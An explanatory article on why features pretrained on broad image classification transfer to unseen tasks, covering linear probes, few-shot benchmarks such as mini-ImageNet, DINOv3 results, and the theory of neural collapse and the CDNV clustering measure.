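# Why features learned on one broad classification task transfer to tasks not known in advance

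## What is a pretrained feature map, and what is unknown when it is trained?

Transfer learning means training a model on one task and reusing part or all of it on another. It is common in machine learning because labelled examples are often scarce or expensive for the target task but plentiful for some other task. In image recognition, engineers usually train a large neural network to sort photographs into many categories, then replace its last layer with a small new classifier trained on whatever labelled examples are available for the new task. The layers they keep often work well on categories that were not in the original training data.

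There are several competing explanations for why this works. A leading one, from Galanti, György and Hutter's *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021), is that classification training gathers the examples of each class into a tight cluster, and that new classes form clusters too. Their *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) gives this explanation a firmer mathematical basis.

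### Cutting a network in two

A neural network for classification is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable weights to compute a new list of numbers from the list before it. The first list is the input, which for a colour photograph holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel.

All the layers before the last one form the feature map $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ of $p$ numbers, called the features of $x$. The last layer is the head $g$, which is usually linear. A linear head has a vector of $p$ weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the scores $w_c \cdot f(x) + b_c$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The whole classifier is $h = g \circ f$, which applies $f$ and then $g$.

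Pretraining fits $f$ together with a first head on a source task, which has $l$ classes and $m$ labelled examples of each. The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For an example whose correct class is $y$, and for which the head computes the scores $s_1, \dots, s_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{c=1}^{l} e^{s_c}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so the loss is close to zero when the score for that class is far above all the others. Training lowers the average loss over the source examples by changing the weights of $f$ and the head in many small steps.

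The target task comes later, with $k$ classes and $n$ labelled examples of each. The old head has outputs for the source classes, so the user discards it, runs the $kn$ labelled inputs through $f$, and fits a new head with $k$ outputs to the resulting feature vectors. When $n$ is small, the task is called few-shot, and a "5-way 1-shot" task has $k = 5$ and $n = 1$.

### One network, two later tasks

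The standard source task uses part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 images, so assuming exactly $m$ examples per class is a small idealisation. A common network is ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million weights without its last layer and produces 2,048 features, according to *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018). Here $f$ maps an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, to those 2,048 features.

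Suppose two people now use this feature map. One wants to tell apart five classes and has five photographs of each. The other works with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes with 500 training images per class.

| | Source task | 5-class task | 100-class task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | $l$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 5 | $k$ = 100 |
| Labelled images per class | $m$ ≈ 1,281 on average | $n$ = 5 | $n$ = 500 |
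| Labelled images in all | 1,281,167 | 25 | 50,000 |
| Weights in $f$ | 23.5 million, trained | the same 23.5 million, unchanged | the same 23.5 million, unchanged |
| Weights and offsets in the head | 2,049,000 | 10,245 | 204,900 |

Both users run the same $f$ and fit only a head, which has $k$ times 2,048 weights and $k$ offsets for $k$ classes. The first user therefore has 10,245 unknowns to fit from 25 labelled images. Many different heads will typically classify all 25 correctly. Whether the chosen head also classifies a new image correctly depends on how $f$ arranges the images in its 2,048 dimensions and on the rule for choosing a head.

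### Ways of fitting the head

A linear probe is a linear head trained on frozen features. The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they attached such classifiers to every layer of a network to measure how useful its features were without affecting the network. They point out that minimising cross-entropy over a linear head is a convex problem, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Kornblith, Shlens and Le fitted their probes this way, with a penalty on large weights. They chose the penalty's strength by trying 45 values on held-out images, but someone with only 25 labelled images has few to hold out.

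Ridge regression avoids the iterative fitting altogether. It treats classification as the prediction of numbers: the target for an image is 1 in the column of its own class and 0 in the others. Put the feature vectors of the $kn$ labelled examples into the rows of a matrix $F$ and these targets into the rows of a matrix $Y$. The head's weight matrix is then

$$W = (F^\top F + \lambda I)^{-1} F^\top Y,$$

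where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the user chooses. The term with $\lambda$ is indispensable in the 5-class case. There $F^\top F$ is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix built from only 25 examples, so it has no inverse, and adding $\lambda I$ gives it one. In effect $\lambda$ trades a close fit to the labelled examples against small weights. Galanti and colleagues used this head in their 2021 experiments and left $f$ untouched.

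The nearest-class-centre rule is simpler still. Average the $n$ feature vectors of each class to get its centre $\hat\mu_c$, and assign a new input to the class whose centre is closest to $f(x)$. With $n = 1$ the centre is just the one example. The rule has nothing to tune, and although it measures distances it is a linear head in disguise, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, show by expanding the square:

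$$\|f(x) - \hat\mu_c\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\,\hat\mu_c \cdot f(x) + \|\hat\mu_c\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it does not affect which distance is smallest. Dropping it and flipping the sign leaves a linear score with $w_c = 2\hat\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\|\hat\mu_c\|^2$. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, conclude from this that the best linear head has an error no higher than that of the nearest-class-centre rule, so a theorem that bounds the rule's error also covers the best linear head. A probe fitted to five images per class may have a higher error than the best linear head, and even a higher error than the nearest-class-centre rule.

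All of these leave $f$ unchanged. Fine-tuning instead starts from the pretrained weights and continues training the whole network, including $f$, on the target examples. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, and they also study a combination that fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes. Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the new task, while linear probing can't because $f$ is frozen. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives this as the main weakness of linear probing on specialised medical images. With few examples, however, fine-tuning risks overfitting, since 23.5 million adjustable weights can fit 25 images in ways that don't help with any others. Snell and colleagues give overfitting as their reason for not retraining on the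 new data.

### Transfer error

To ask whether $f$ is good for tasks nobody has specified yet, one needs a score that does not depend on a particular task. Galanti, György and Hutter build it in two stages. For a single target task, described by a probability distribution $P$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, the error of a classifier $h$ is the chance that it mislabels a fresh example:

$$L_P(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,h(x) \neq y\,].$$

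Write $S$ for the labelled target examples, $n$ from each class, and $h_{f,S}$ for the classifier made of the frozen $f$ and a head fitted to $S$. The transfer error of $f$ is then

$$L_{\mathcal D}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\big[\,L_P(h_{f,S})\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The inner average is over the random choice of labelled examples, which matters a good deal when there are only five per class and one might be a bad photograph. The outer average is over target tasks, whose classes are drawn at random from a pool of possible classes, $\mathcal D$. Transfer error is the expected error on a random new task after fitting a head to a few randomly chosen labelled examples from that task.

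Experimenters estimate transfer error by averaging over randomly drawn tasks. Galanti and colleagues (2021) drew 100 random tasks of five classes each, all from classes absent from the source task. They fitted a head for each task, tested it on 100 further images per class, and averaged the errors. Random guessing among $k$ classes has an error of $1 - 1/k$, which is 80% for five classes and 99% for a hundred, so transfer errors for different $k$ are not directly comparable.

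The transfer error is an average over tasks, so a feature map with a low transfer error may still fail badly on a particular task. It also depends on the pool $\mathcal D$, so a low value may not carry over to classes from a different pool. The theory assumes that the source and target classes are drawn independently from the same pool. This is plausible when both are random sets of everyday objects, but much less so when one set consists of photographs and the other of X-rays.

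### What the pretrainer cannot know

People usually train $f$ before the target task exists, or at least before anyone has described it. They don't know which classes the task will use. ImageNet's classes include 120 breeds of dog, but no list could anticipate every distinction that a later user will care about. The number of classes $k$ and the number of examples $n$ are also unknown, as the two users above illustrate. The kind of input may change too. CIFAR-100 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Kornblith and colleagues had to enlarge them for a network trained on 224-pixel photographs. The later task may not even be classification. *DINOv3* (2025) kept one large image model frozen and built systems on top of it to find objects, outline them and estimate depth.

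Galanti and colleagues stress that not knowing the target tasks limits how far anyone can design the pretraining to suit them. Another line of research assumes the designer knows that the target tasks will be few-shot and can train for that. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, state the principle as "test and train conditions must match". They train the network over thousands of episodes, each a small task like those it will be tested on. In each episode, they pick a few source classes and a few labelled examples of each, have the network classify other images of those classes using only these examples, and update the weights according to its mistakes.

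Here the training of $f$ itself depends on $k$ and $n$. Snell and colleagues found that it is usually best to use the same $n in the training episodes as in the test. Matching the number of classes was not best, so for 5-way tests on photographs they trained with episodes of 20 or 30 classes. They conjectured that the harder problem forces $f$ to make finer distinctions.

Guessing $n$ wrongly can reduce accuracy. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, report that a network trained on 10-shot episodes was 9 percentage points less accurate on 1-shot tasks than one trained on 1-shot episodes. They explain that a centre estimated from one image is noisy, and that training with ten images per class puts less pressure on the network to reduce that noise. They add that nobody can expect to know $n$ beforehand in real use, and they propose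 correcting the features after training so that a single network can be used for any $n$.

Ordinary pretraining on a source task uses neither $k$ nor $n$, so neither can be set wrongly. Its accuracy on few-shot tasks is still competitive with that of the specialised methods.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University study, for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. They chose "foundation" because such a model is "itself incomplete but serves as the common basis" for many others, and they rejected "task-agnostic model" because it describes only the manner of training. Their examples were large models of language and images, such as GPT-3. Galanti, György and Hutter use the term more loosely, for any feature map $f$ that works across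 many target tasks. The networks in their 2021 experiments learned to distinguish 5 to 60 source classes.

### Why success is surprising

The source loss depends only on the scores of the $l$ source classes. Suppose a feature map sends all images of each source class to a single point, with a different point for each class. If the points are well placed, a linear head can separate them and, by scaling up its weights, bring the source loss as close to zero as one likes. But if one source class is "teapot" and the target task is to classify teapots by five makers, all five target classes land on the same point, and no head can tell them apart, however many examples it is trained on.

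Later steps could not recover information that $f$ had discarded. Alain and Bengio point out that, in networks generally, information about the input never increases from one layer to the next. They also repeat the common view that the early layers of an image network are fairly general while the last ones are specific to the training data. The reused features come from the end of $f$, one step before the source labels, where the loss acts on them most directly. The loss rewards separating the $l$ source classes and has no term that obviously favours features useful for other classes.

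## How well do features trained without knowledge of the task perform?

Until about 2019, most researchers who wanted high few-shot accuracy trained for it directly, using the kind of episodes that Vinyals and colleagues had introduced. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, and Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, compared methods built for few-shot tasks with versions of an ordinary classifier, trained on all the source classes at once and then reused for each target task. Both groups found that the ordinary classifiers kept up with the few-shot methods.

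### The 5-way test

The most common benchmark was mini-ImageNet, which has 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes with 600 images each, at 84 by 84 pixels. The usual split uses 64 classes for training, 16 for choosing settings and 20 for testing. Each 5-way task uses five of the 20 test classes, with one or five labelled images of each. Dhillon and colleagues tested on 15 further images per class and averaged the results over 1,000 tasks.

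Tian and colleagues merged the 64 source classes into a single task, trained a 12-layer network (ResNet-12) on it with cross-entropy, and then froze the network. For each test task, they made five altered copies of each labelled image, scaled the feature vectors to length one, and fitted a linear head (the linear probe of the previous section) by logistic regression. Accuracy was 62.0% with one labelled image per class and 79.6% with five.

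Self-distillation improved on this. A second network of the same design trains on the same images. Half of its loss comes from the true labels, and the other half rewards agreement with the probabilities the first network assigns to the classes. These probabilities carry information that a single label lacks, for instance that a white goat looks more like a brown horse than like an airplane. After two rounds the scores rose to 64.8% and 82.1%.

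The following rows come from a table of published results compiled by Galanti and colleagues. MAML trains the starting weights so that a few update steps on a new task improve the network a lot. MetaOptNet trains $f$ through a linear classifier that it refits in every episode. WRN-28-10 is a residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the standard width.

| Method | Training of $f$ | Network | 1-shot (%) | 5-shot (%) |
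|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | episodes | 4 layers, 32 filters each | 48.7 | 63.1 |
| Prototypical Networks | episodes | 4 layers, 64 filters each | 49.4 | 68.2 |
| MetaOptNet | episodes | ResNet-12 | 62.6 | 78.6 |
| Dhillon and colleagues, fine-tuned | one classifier | WRN-28-10 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, simple | one classifier | ResNet-12 | 62.0 | 79.6 |
| Tian and colleagues, distilled | one classifier | ResNet-12 | 64.8 | 82.1 |
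| Galanti and colleagues, ridge head | one classifier | WRN-28-4 | 61.3 | 74.7 |

### How far the table supports the comparison

The networks in the table differ, and the choice of network greatly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark made from CIFAR-100, Prototypical Networks scored 55.5% in the 1-shot test with a four-layer network and 72.2% with a ResNet-12. The 16-point gap between MAML and the distilled classifier is therefore weak evidence about which way of training is better.

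The fairest comparison in the table is between MetaOptNet and the simple version of Tian and colleagues' method, which use the same ResNet-12. MetaOptNet is 0.6 points ahead with one example and 1.0 behind with five. The 95% margin on each 1-shot figure is about 0.6 points, so the two are tied. Tian and colleagues also tried a four-layer network with 64 filters per layer, which scored 55.3% with one example and 71.6% with five, well above Prototypical Networks. But two other episodic methods did about as well with networks of that size: PARN reached 55.2% and 71.6%, and GCR 53.2% and 72.3%. Ordinary training therefore matched episodic training on equal networks, and its lead in the table comes from distillation, which the episodic methods did not use.

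The choice of head also accounts for some of the differences. With the same frozen features, Tian and colleagues got 56.3% in the 1-shot test by assigning each image to its nearest labelled neighbour and 58.7% by logistic regression, which rose to 61.6% when they scaled the features to length one. Galanti and colleagues attribute their lower scores to using ridge regression where Tian and colleagues used logistic regression. Their best scores also depended on a learning-rate schedule and on picking the network with the best source accuracy. With neither, the ridge head scored 58.1% and 72.0%.

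Dhillon and colleagues' 65.7% needs the most care because they fine-tuned the whole network on each task instead of freezing its features. They also used the unlabelled test images, training the network to make confident predictions on them. Most rival methods did not have this information. With fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, they scored 57.7% and 78.2%. Without fine-tuning, they scored 56.2% and 73.3%, which is below MetaOptNet. In this last version, they built the new classifier on the old head's source-class scores, one layer later than usual.

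Tian and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 and got 61.1% in the 1-shot test with frozen features. They concluded that fine-tuning on so few images had lowered accuracy.

Accuracy on single tasks varies much more than these averages suggest. Dhillon and colleagues' frozen version has a 95% margin of error of 0.64 points over 1,000 tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points between tasks. Some of this is noise from testing on only 75 images per task. The rest reflects real differences in difficulty, which are large compared with the gaps between most of the leading methods. Dhillon and colleagues also warn that published results used different versions of mini-ImageNet, and that some groups also trained on the 16 validation classes.

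### Other numbers of classes and other kinds of image

Dhillon and colleagues varied the number of classes per task, $k$, from 5 to 160 on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of 14.2 million images. They pretrained on the 7,491 classes with more than 1,000 images each and drew target tasks from 13,007 rarer classes. The results below use no fine-tuning. The new head compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class, which is close to the nearest-class-centre rule.

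| Target classes $k$ | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, $n$ = 1 (%) | 87.2 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 49.2 | 40.6 |
| Accuracy, $n$ = 5 (%) | 95.7 | 91.0 | 84.8 | 78.1 | 70.1 | 61.9 |

With 160 classes and one labelled image of each, the frozen network scored 40.6%, compared with 0.6% for guessing. Fine-tuning on the unlabelled test images, which helped a lot on mini-ImageNet, made almost no difference here. The 5-way 1-shot score is 31 points above the 56.2% that the same kind of head scored on mini-ImageNet. Dhillon and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger number of source classes, but the target classes and the number of source images also changed.

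Meta-Dataset combines ten collections of different kinds of images, including handwritten characters, sketches, fungi and traffic signs, and its tasks vary in their numbers of classes and examples. Tian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on 712 ImageNet classes, froze it and fitted logistic regression to its features. Their accuracy averaged 68.0% over the ten collections. The best published scores on each collection, from any of seven methods and three network designs, averaged 60.9%. Their method scored higher than the best published result on nine collections and lower on aircraft, 63.1% to 68.7%.

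### Whether a better source classifier gives better features

If ordinary classification produces useful features, a network that classifies the source images more accurately might produce more useful ones. Kornblith and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 16 network designs whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They measured each design on 12 other image datasets, which covered subjects such as food, cars, pets, textures and scenes and had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images each.

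"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" (Kornblith et al., 2019) compared the ImageNet accuracy of 16 networks with their average accuracy on other datasets. The correlation was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, but only 0.55 when the same designs were trained from scratch on each dataset. Before averaging, the paper converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that a gain from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts more than a gain from 50% to 51%.

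The correlation of 0.99 holds only for networks trained with the same recipe. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained all 16 networks with the same settings. When they used the weights that the networks' developers had published, the frozen-feature correlation was low and not statistically significant, because the developers had used different training recipes. Choosing the network with the best ImageNet score, which looked like a simple rule at the time, is therefore unreliable when the recipes differ.

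Training choices still affect how well features transfer in current work. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained an 18-layer residual network and a small vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another) on ImageNet labels. They kept the design, data and training budget fixed and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns each error signal into a change of weights. Linear heads on the frozen features did better on new tasks when the features had been trained with Muon than with either of the standard optimisers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent.

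Kornblith and colleagues also found that fine-tuning beat a linear probe on frozen features in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset. The probe did as well or better when there were few labelled images, between 47 and 800 in total, which is the range that matters for few-shot use.

### Frozen features in 2025 and 2026

The largest change since then is that the strongest frozen features no longer depend on class labels. Self-supervised networks long trailed supervised ones. *DINOv3* reports that the best linear probe on self-supervised features reached 38.2% accuracy on ImageNet in 2018, 75.3% in 2020 and 86.5% in 2023. The DINOv3 model, which Meta released in August 2025, has 6.7 billion weights and reached 88.4%.

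The table compares it with ViT-22B, a network trained to classify billions of labelled images, and with PEcore, trained on images paired with text. In each case, the features are frozen and a linear head is trained on them using ImageNet. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A contain deliberately difficult photographs, and ImageNet-R contains artistic and stylised versions of ImageNet classes.

| Test set (accuracy, %) | ViT-22B, class labels | PEcore, paired text | DINOv3, no labels |
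|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 89.5 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 90.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 94.3 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 83.8 | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| ObjectNet | 74.3 | 80.2 | 79.0 |

The ViT-22B figures come from a somewhat different test procedure, so small differences between them and the other figures aren't meaningful. All three networks score about the same on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the supervised network scores lower on the two difficult sets.

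ConvNeXt networks allow a closer comparison because the same design has been trained both with and without labels. Versions trained on ImageNet-22k labels already existed when the Meta researchers trained ConvNeXts, among other smaller networks, to reproduce the outputs of their large self-supervised network. For the largest ConvNeXt, with images of 256 by 256 pixels, the supervised version was slightly ahead on ImageNet with corrected labels, 89.6% to 88.9%. The self-supervised version led by 81.3% to 58.4% on ImageNet-R and by 59.3% to 55.0% on ObjectNet, and was much better at labelling every pixel of a scene. The supervised features were thus a little better for classes and images like those in training and worse for nearly everything else. The absence of labels may not be the whole reason, since the large network had also trained on a much bigger image collection.

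The DINOv3 evaluation includes 11 of the 12 small datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used, so comparing the two shows how much frozen features have improved. In 2018 their best results after fine-tuning were 93.3% on car models and 89.0% on aircraft types. A linear head on frozen DINOv3 features reached 95.0% and 88.2%. DINOv3 averaged 93.0% over its 12 small datasets, against 94.5% for PEcore. The gap was wider where the classes depend on reading text or symbols. On street signs, DINOv3 scored 87.5% and PEcore 94.8%.

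Independent work supports the DINOv3 figures. *CanViT* (2026) trained its own linear heads on five smaller DINOv3 networks and matched or exceeded the published accuracy on ImageNet with corrected labels. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026) applied linear probes to DINOv3, its predecessor DINOv2, and AIMv2, a network trained on images and text.

### Ninety-five datasets and seven kinds of data

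All the results so far concern images. In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, Lafrance (2026) ran one classification procedure on 95 datasets of images, audio, speech, text, molecules, time series and ordinary tables. He left every feature extractor unchanged and varied only the steps after it.

Lafrance replaced the linear head with three stages. First, a small network maps the features to 256 dimensions, pushing the classes towards directions that are equally far apart. New inputs are then classified by TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained to label the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows supplied with them, without further training. The last stage rescales the probabilities to match how often the answers are correct. Lafrance compared this method with the best of several tuned simple methods on the same features, usually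 a linear probe or boosted decision trees, and counted a difference within one percentage point as a tie.

The procedure won or tied on 27 of 35 datasets in the group that mixes kinds of data, and on 54 of 59 in a second group that contains only ordinary tables. However, only 18 of the 95 datasets use features from a pretrained network, and the rest use raw table columns or hand-designed measurements, so the total overstates the relevance to feature reuse. The 18 break down as follows.

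| Data | Pretrained networks | Datasets | Won or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | DINOv2, CLIP, Phikon | 6 | 5 |
| Sounds | AST, Wav2Vec2 | 3 | 2 |
| Speech | HuBERT | 1 | 0 |
| Text | SBERT | 5 | 3 |
| Molecules | ChemBERTa | 3 | 3 |

On 17 of these 18, the new procedure gained little or nothing over the tuned simple method, which for pretrained features was a linear probe. The exception was a dataset of city noises with features from Wav2Vec2, a network pretrained on speech, where the gain was 9.2 points. Lafrance attributes it to a mismatch between the features and the task. So for most pretrained features, a well-tuned linear probe performs about as well as a far more elaborate classifier. This result applies to datasets with at least 1,000 labelled examples and is not direct evidence about tasks with five.

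The stage that spreads the classes apart had mixed effects. Without it, the win-or-tie rate fell from five in six to three in six on images but rose from three in five to four in five on text. These samples are very small, and a plain linear probe on the unmodified image features also won or tied in five of the six image comparisons.

Full fine-tuning of a specialised network usually gave higher accuracy than the frozen approach but took much more computing time. Lafrance also describes a mistake of his own that matters for every benchmark of this kind, because a low score from a weak head can look like a fault in the features. An early version compared the procedure with an untuned linear probe and showed gains of around 41 points on three audio datasets. More than half of that gain disappeared when the comparison used tuned decision trees on the same features.

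### How much the target classes resemble the source classes

Mini-ImageNet splits a single random sample of ImageNet classes into source and target classes, so it comes close to meeting Galanti and colleagues' assumption that both are drawn from one pool. This makes the benchmark suitable for testing their theory, but a poor guide to how well features transfer to tasks with classes from other sources.

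Accuracy can depend heavily on how classes are split between source and target. CIFAR-FS and FC100 use the same 100 CIFAR classes, but CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC100 keeps source and target classes in separate broad categories. With the same method and network, Tian and colleagues scored 71.5% on 1-shot tasks from CIFAR-FS and 42.6% on those from FC100. Distance from the source classes is probably not the only cause of the gap, because grouping also makes the target classes more alike and so harder to tell apart. A grouped split does not always give low scores. TieredImageNet also separates broad categories, but it has 351 source classes, and the same method scored 69.7% there against 62.0% on mini-ImageNet.

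The larger transfer datasets overlap with ImageNet more directly. Kornblith and colleagues point out that most of the cat and dog breeds in their pets dataset are ImageNet classes, and that ImageNet has 59 classes of birds and around 45 of food. It has only ten broad classes of car, such as "sports car", while the car dataset has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. ImageNet contains more car photographs than the car dataset, 12,455 against 8,144, but without the finer labels. On the car dataset, a fine-tuned pretrained network reached 93.3% accuracy and the same network trained from scratch reached 92.7%, so pretraining added only 0.6 percentage points.

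It is even harder to say which classes are new to DINOv3, because its training images included ImageNet, without the labels, and a very large general collection. A high score on birds or flowers shows that the features separate those classes, but the network may already have processed many thousands of bird and flower photographs. Of the results here, the Meta-Dataset scores on handwritten characters and sketches come closest to testing unfamiliar material. The ImageNet classifier scored 64.9% on the characters and 62.5% on the sketches, which was better than the specialised methods but well below its 91.6% on flowers.

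## What does classification training do to the features?

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found the pattern on which Galanti and colleagues build their explanation. They trained 480 networks across three designs and seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had classified practically every training image correctly, a period they call the terminal phase. The features kept changing during this phase, in much the same way whatever the design or dataset, and they named this change neural collapse.

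### Four properties

Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of the training images in class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average over all classes. The first property of neural collapse is that the spread of feature vectors inside each class shrinks towards zero, so two different photographs of teapots end up with nearly the same 2,048-number feature vector.

Meanwhile the class averages move into a symmetrical arrangement. Measured from $\mu_G$, they all become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle. The symmetry fixes that angle. Let $u_1, \dots, u_l$ be the averages, centred on $\mu_G$ and scaled to length one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between any two. Centred averages of equal length sum to zero, so

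$$0 = \Big\|\sum_{c=1}^{l} u_c\Big\|^2 = l + l(l-1)\rho, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \rho = -\frac{1}{l-1}.$$

With two classes, the averages point in opposite directions. With three, they lie 120 degrees apart, and with four, they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so any two averages are almost at right angles. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so no set of $l$ directions has an average pairwise cosine below $-1/(l-1)$. The simplex reaches this limit, so it separates all pairs at once as widely as possible.

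As the features change, the head's weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ comes to point in the same direction as $\mu_c - \mu_G$, and the ratio of their lengths is the same for all classes.

Finally, the network's decisions come to match those of the nearest-class-centre rule. If the averages are centred and equally long, the term $\|\mu_c\|^2$ in the rule's linear score is the same for every class, so a head whose weights align with the averages ranks the classes as the rule does. Papyan and colleagues found that the share of test images on which the network and the rule disagreed fell towards zero as training went on. They also proved that tight clusters and a simplex are enough to produce the other two properties, provided that the head has either the smallest squared error or the largest margin possible for those features.

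Agreement with the nearest-class-centre rule is weak evidence of neural collapse. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small image networks more than 3,900 times with different optimisers and settings. Whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, the network agreed with the rule, whether or not the other properties of collapse had appeared.

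### Why the loss keeps falling after every answer is right

A network classifies an example correctly whenever the correct class has the highest score, but cross-entropy also depends on how large its lead is. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a score 10 points above all the others. The loss is $\log(1 + 999e^{-10})$, or about 0.044. With a lead of 20 points it is about 0.000002. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by widening the lead, even when the answer is already correct.

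Scaling up the head's weights would increase the correct class's lead without rearranging the features, but weight decay limits this by shrinking every weight slightly at each training step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Further gains therefore have to come from rearranging the features.

A simplified model shows why tight clusters are the best arrangement. Treat the feature vector of each training image as a list of numbers that training may set freely, and penalise the squared lengths of these vectors as well as the head's weights. The average squared length within a class satisfies

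$$\text{average of } \|f(x)\|^2 = \|\mu_c\|^2 + v_c,$$

where $v_c$ is the spread, meaning the average squared distance from $\mu_c$. Now move every image of the class to $\mu_c$. The penalty falls by exactly the spread. The cross-entropy cannot rise, because it is a convex function of the features when the head is fixed, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Spread costs something and buys nothing, so the best solution has none.

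A similar argument favours the simplex. If the head's weights line up with the class averages, the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ is proportional to one minus the cosine of the angle between their averages. The closest pairs contribute most of the loss, so widening their angles at the expense of pairs that are already far apart reduces the loss until all the angles are equal. Papyan and colleagues used a different argument to prove that, among class averages of limited length, the simplex and its rotations give the fewest errors when a little random noise blurs every feature vector.

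### What the proofs cover

Researchers call the simplified model the unconstrained features model. It includes labels but no images, so it would predict the same collapse if someone shuffled the labels at random. It can explain why training images cluster, but not where the network will place a new image in feature space.

Many proofs about this model identify the best solution without showing that training reaches it. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proves that training does reach it for cross-entropy without weight decay, provided that the classes are equal in size, the number of classes is a power of two, and the starting weights are specially chosen. Without weight decay, the weights grow forever and only their proportions settle. These proportions approach those of the collapsed solution, which has the smallest weights and features that give every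 correct class a fixed lead in score. The approach becomes exponentially slower as the scores grow, and from some starting points training can stay near a different arrangement for an arbitrarily long time.

This slowness probably explains why Zhao and colleagues found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in practice. In their runs of 200 passes through the data, more weight decay gave stronger collapse with every optimiser they tried.

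*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) gives the proof that comes closest to real networks. It models the input data and the whole network, and shows that the best possible weights give approximate collapse, which gets closer to exact as the network gets deeper. The proof relies on the weight penalty for $f$ becoming very small with depth. In a residual network, each block adds a small correction to its input. For example, a chain of $L$ blocks can multiply a number by about 7.4, which is $e^2$, if each block multiplies it by $1 + 2/L$. The sum of the squared weights is then $L \times (2/L)^2 = 4/L$, or 0.4 for 10 blocks and 0.04 for 100. A very deep network can therefore map each training image to any feature vector with almost no penalty. That leaves only the penalty on the head, as in the simplified model.

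The theorem has several conditions:

- every class has the same number of examples
- identical inputs always have the same label
- the network rescales its features to a standard size after each block (LayerNorm)
- training penalises large weights, and for blocks with two layers the penalty outside the head must weaken as depth grows.

It also describes only the best possible weights, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find. Súkeník and colleagues therefore trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on small image and text datasets. Collapse strengthened with depth in these networks too, although they were trained for 5,000 passes through the data, far longer than usual.

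### Measuring the clusters

Galanti and colleagues needed a measure of clustering that applies to one pair of classes at a time, because errors happen between pairs. Papyan and colleagues had used a single number for all classes together. The class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) of class $i$ relative to class $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \frac{v_i}{\|\mu_i - \mu_j\|^2}.$$

Suppose class $i$ has a spread of 1 and its average is at distance 4 from the average of class $j$. After more training, the spread is 0.25 and the distance is 5. The last column of the table is for the earlier features multiplied by ten.

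| | Earlier | After more training | Earlier features × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread $v_i$ | 1 | 0.25 | 100 |
| Distance between averages | 4 | 5 | 40 |
| CDNV | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0.25/25 = 0.01 | 100/1,600 = 0.0625 |

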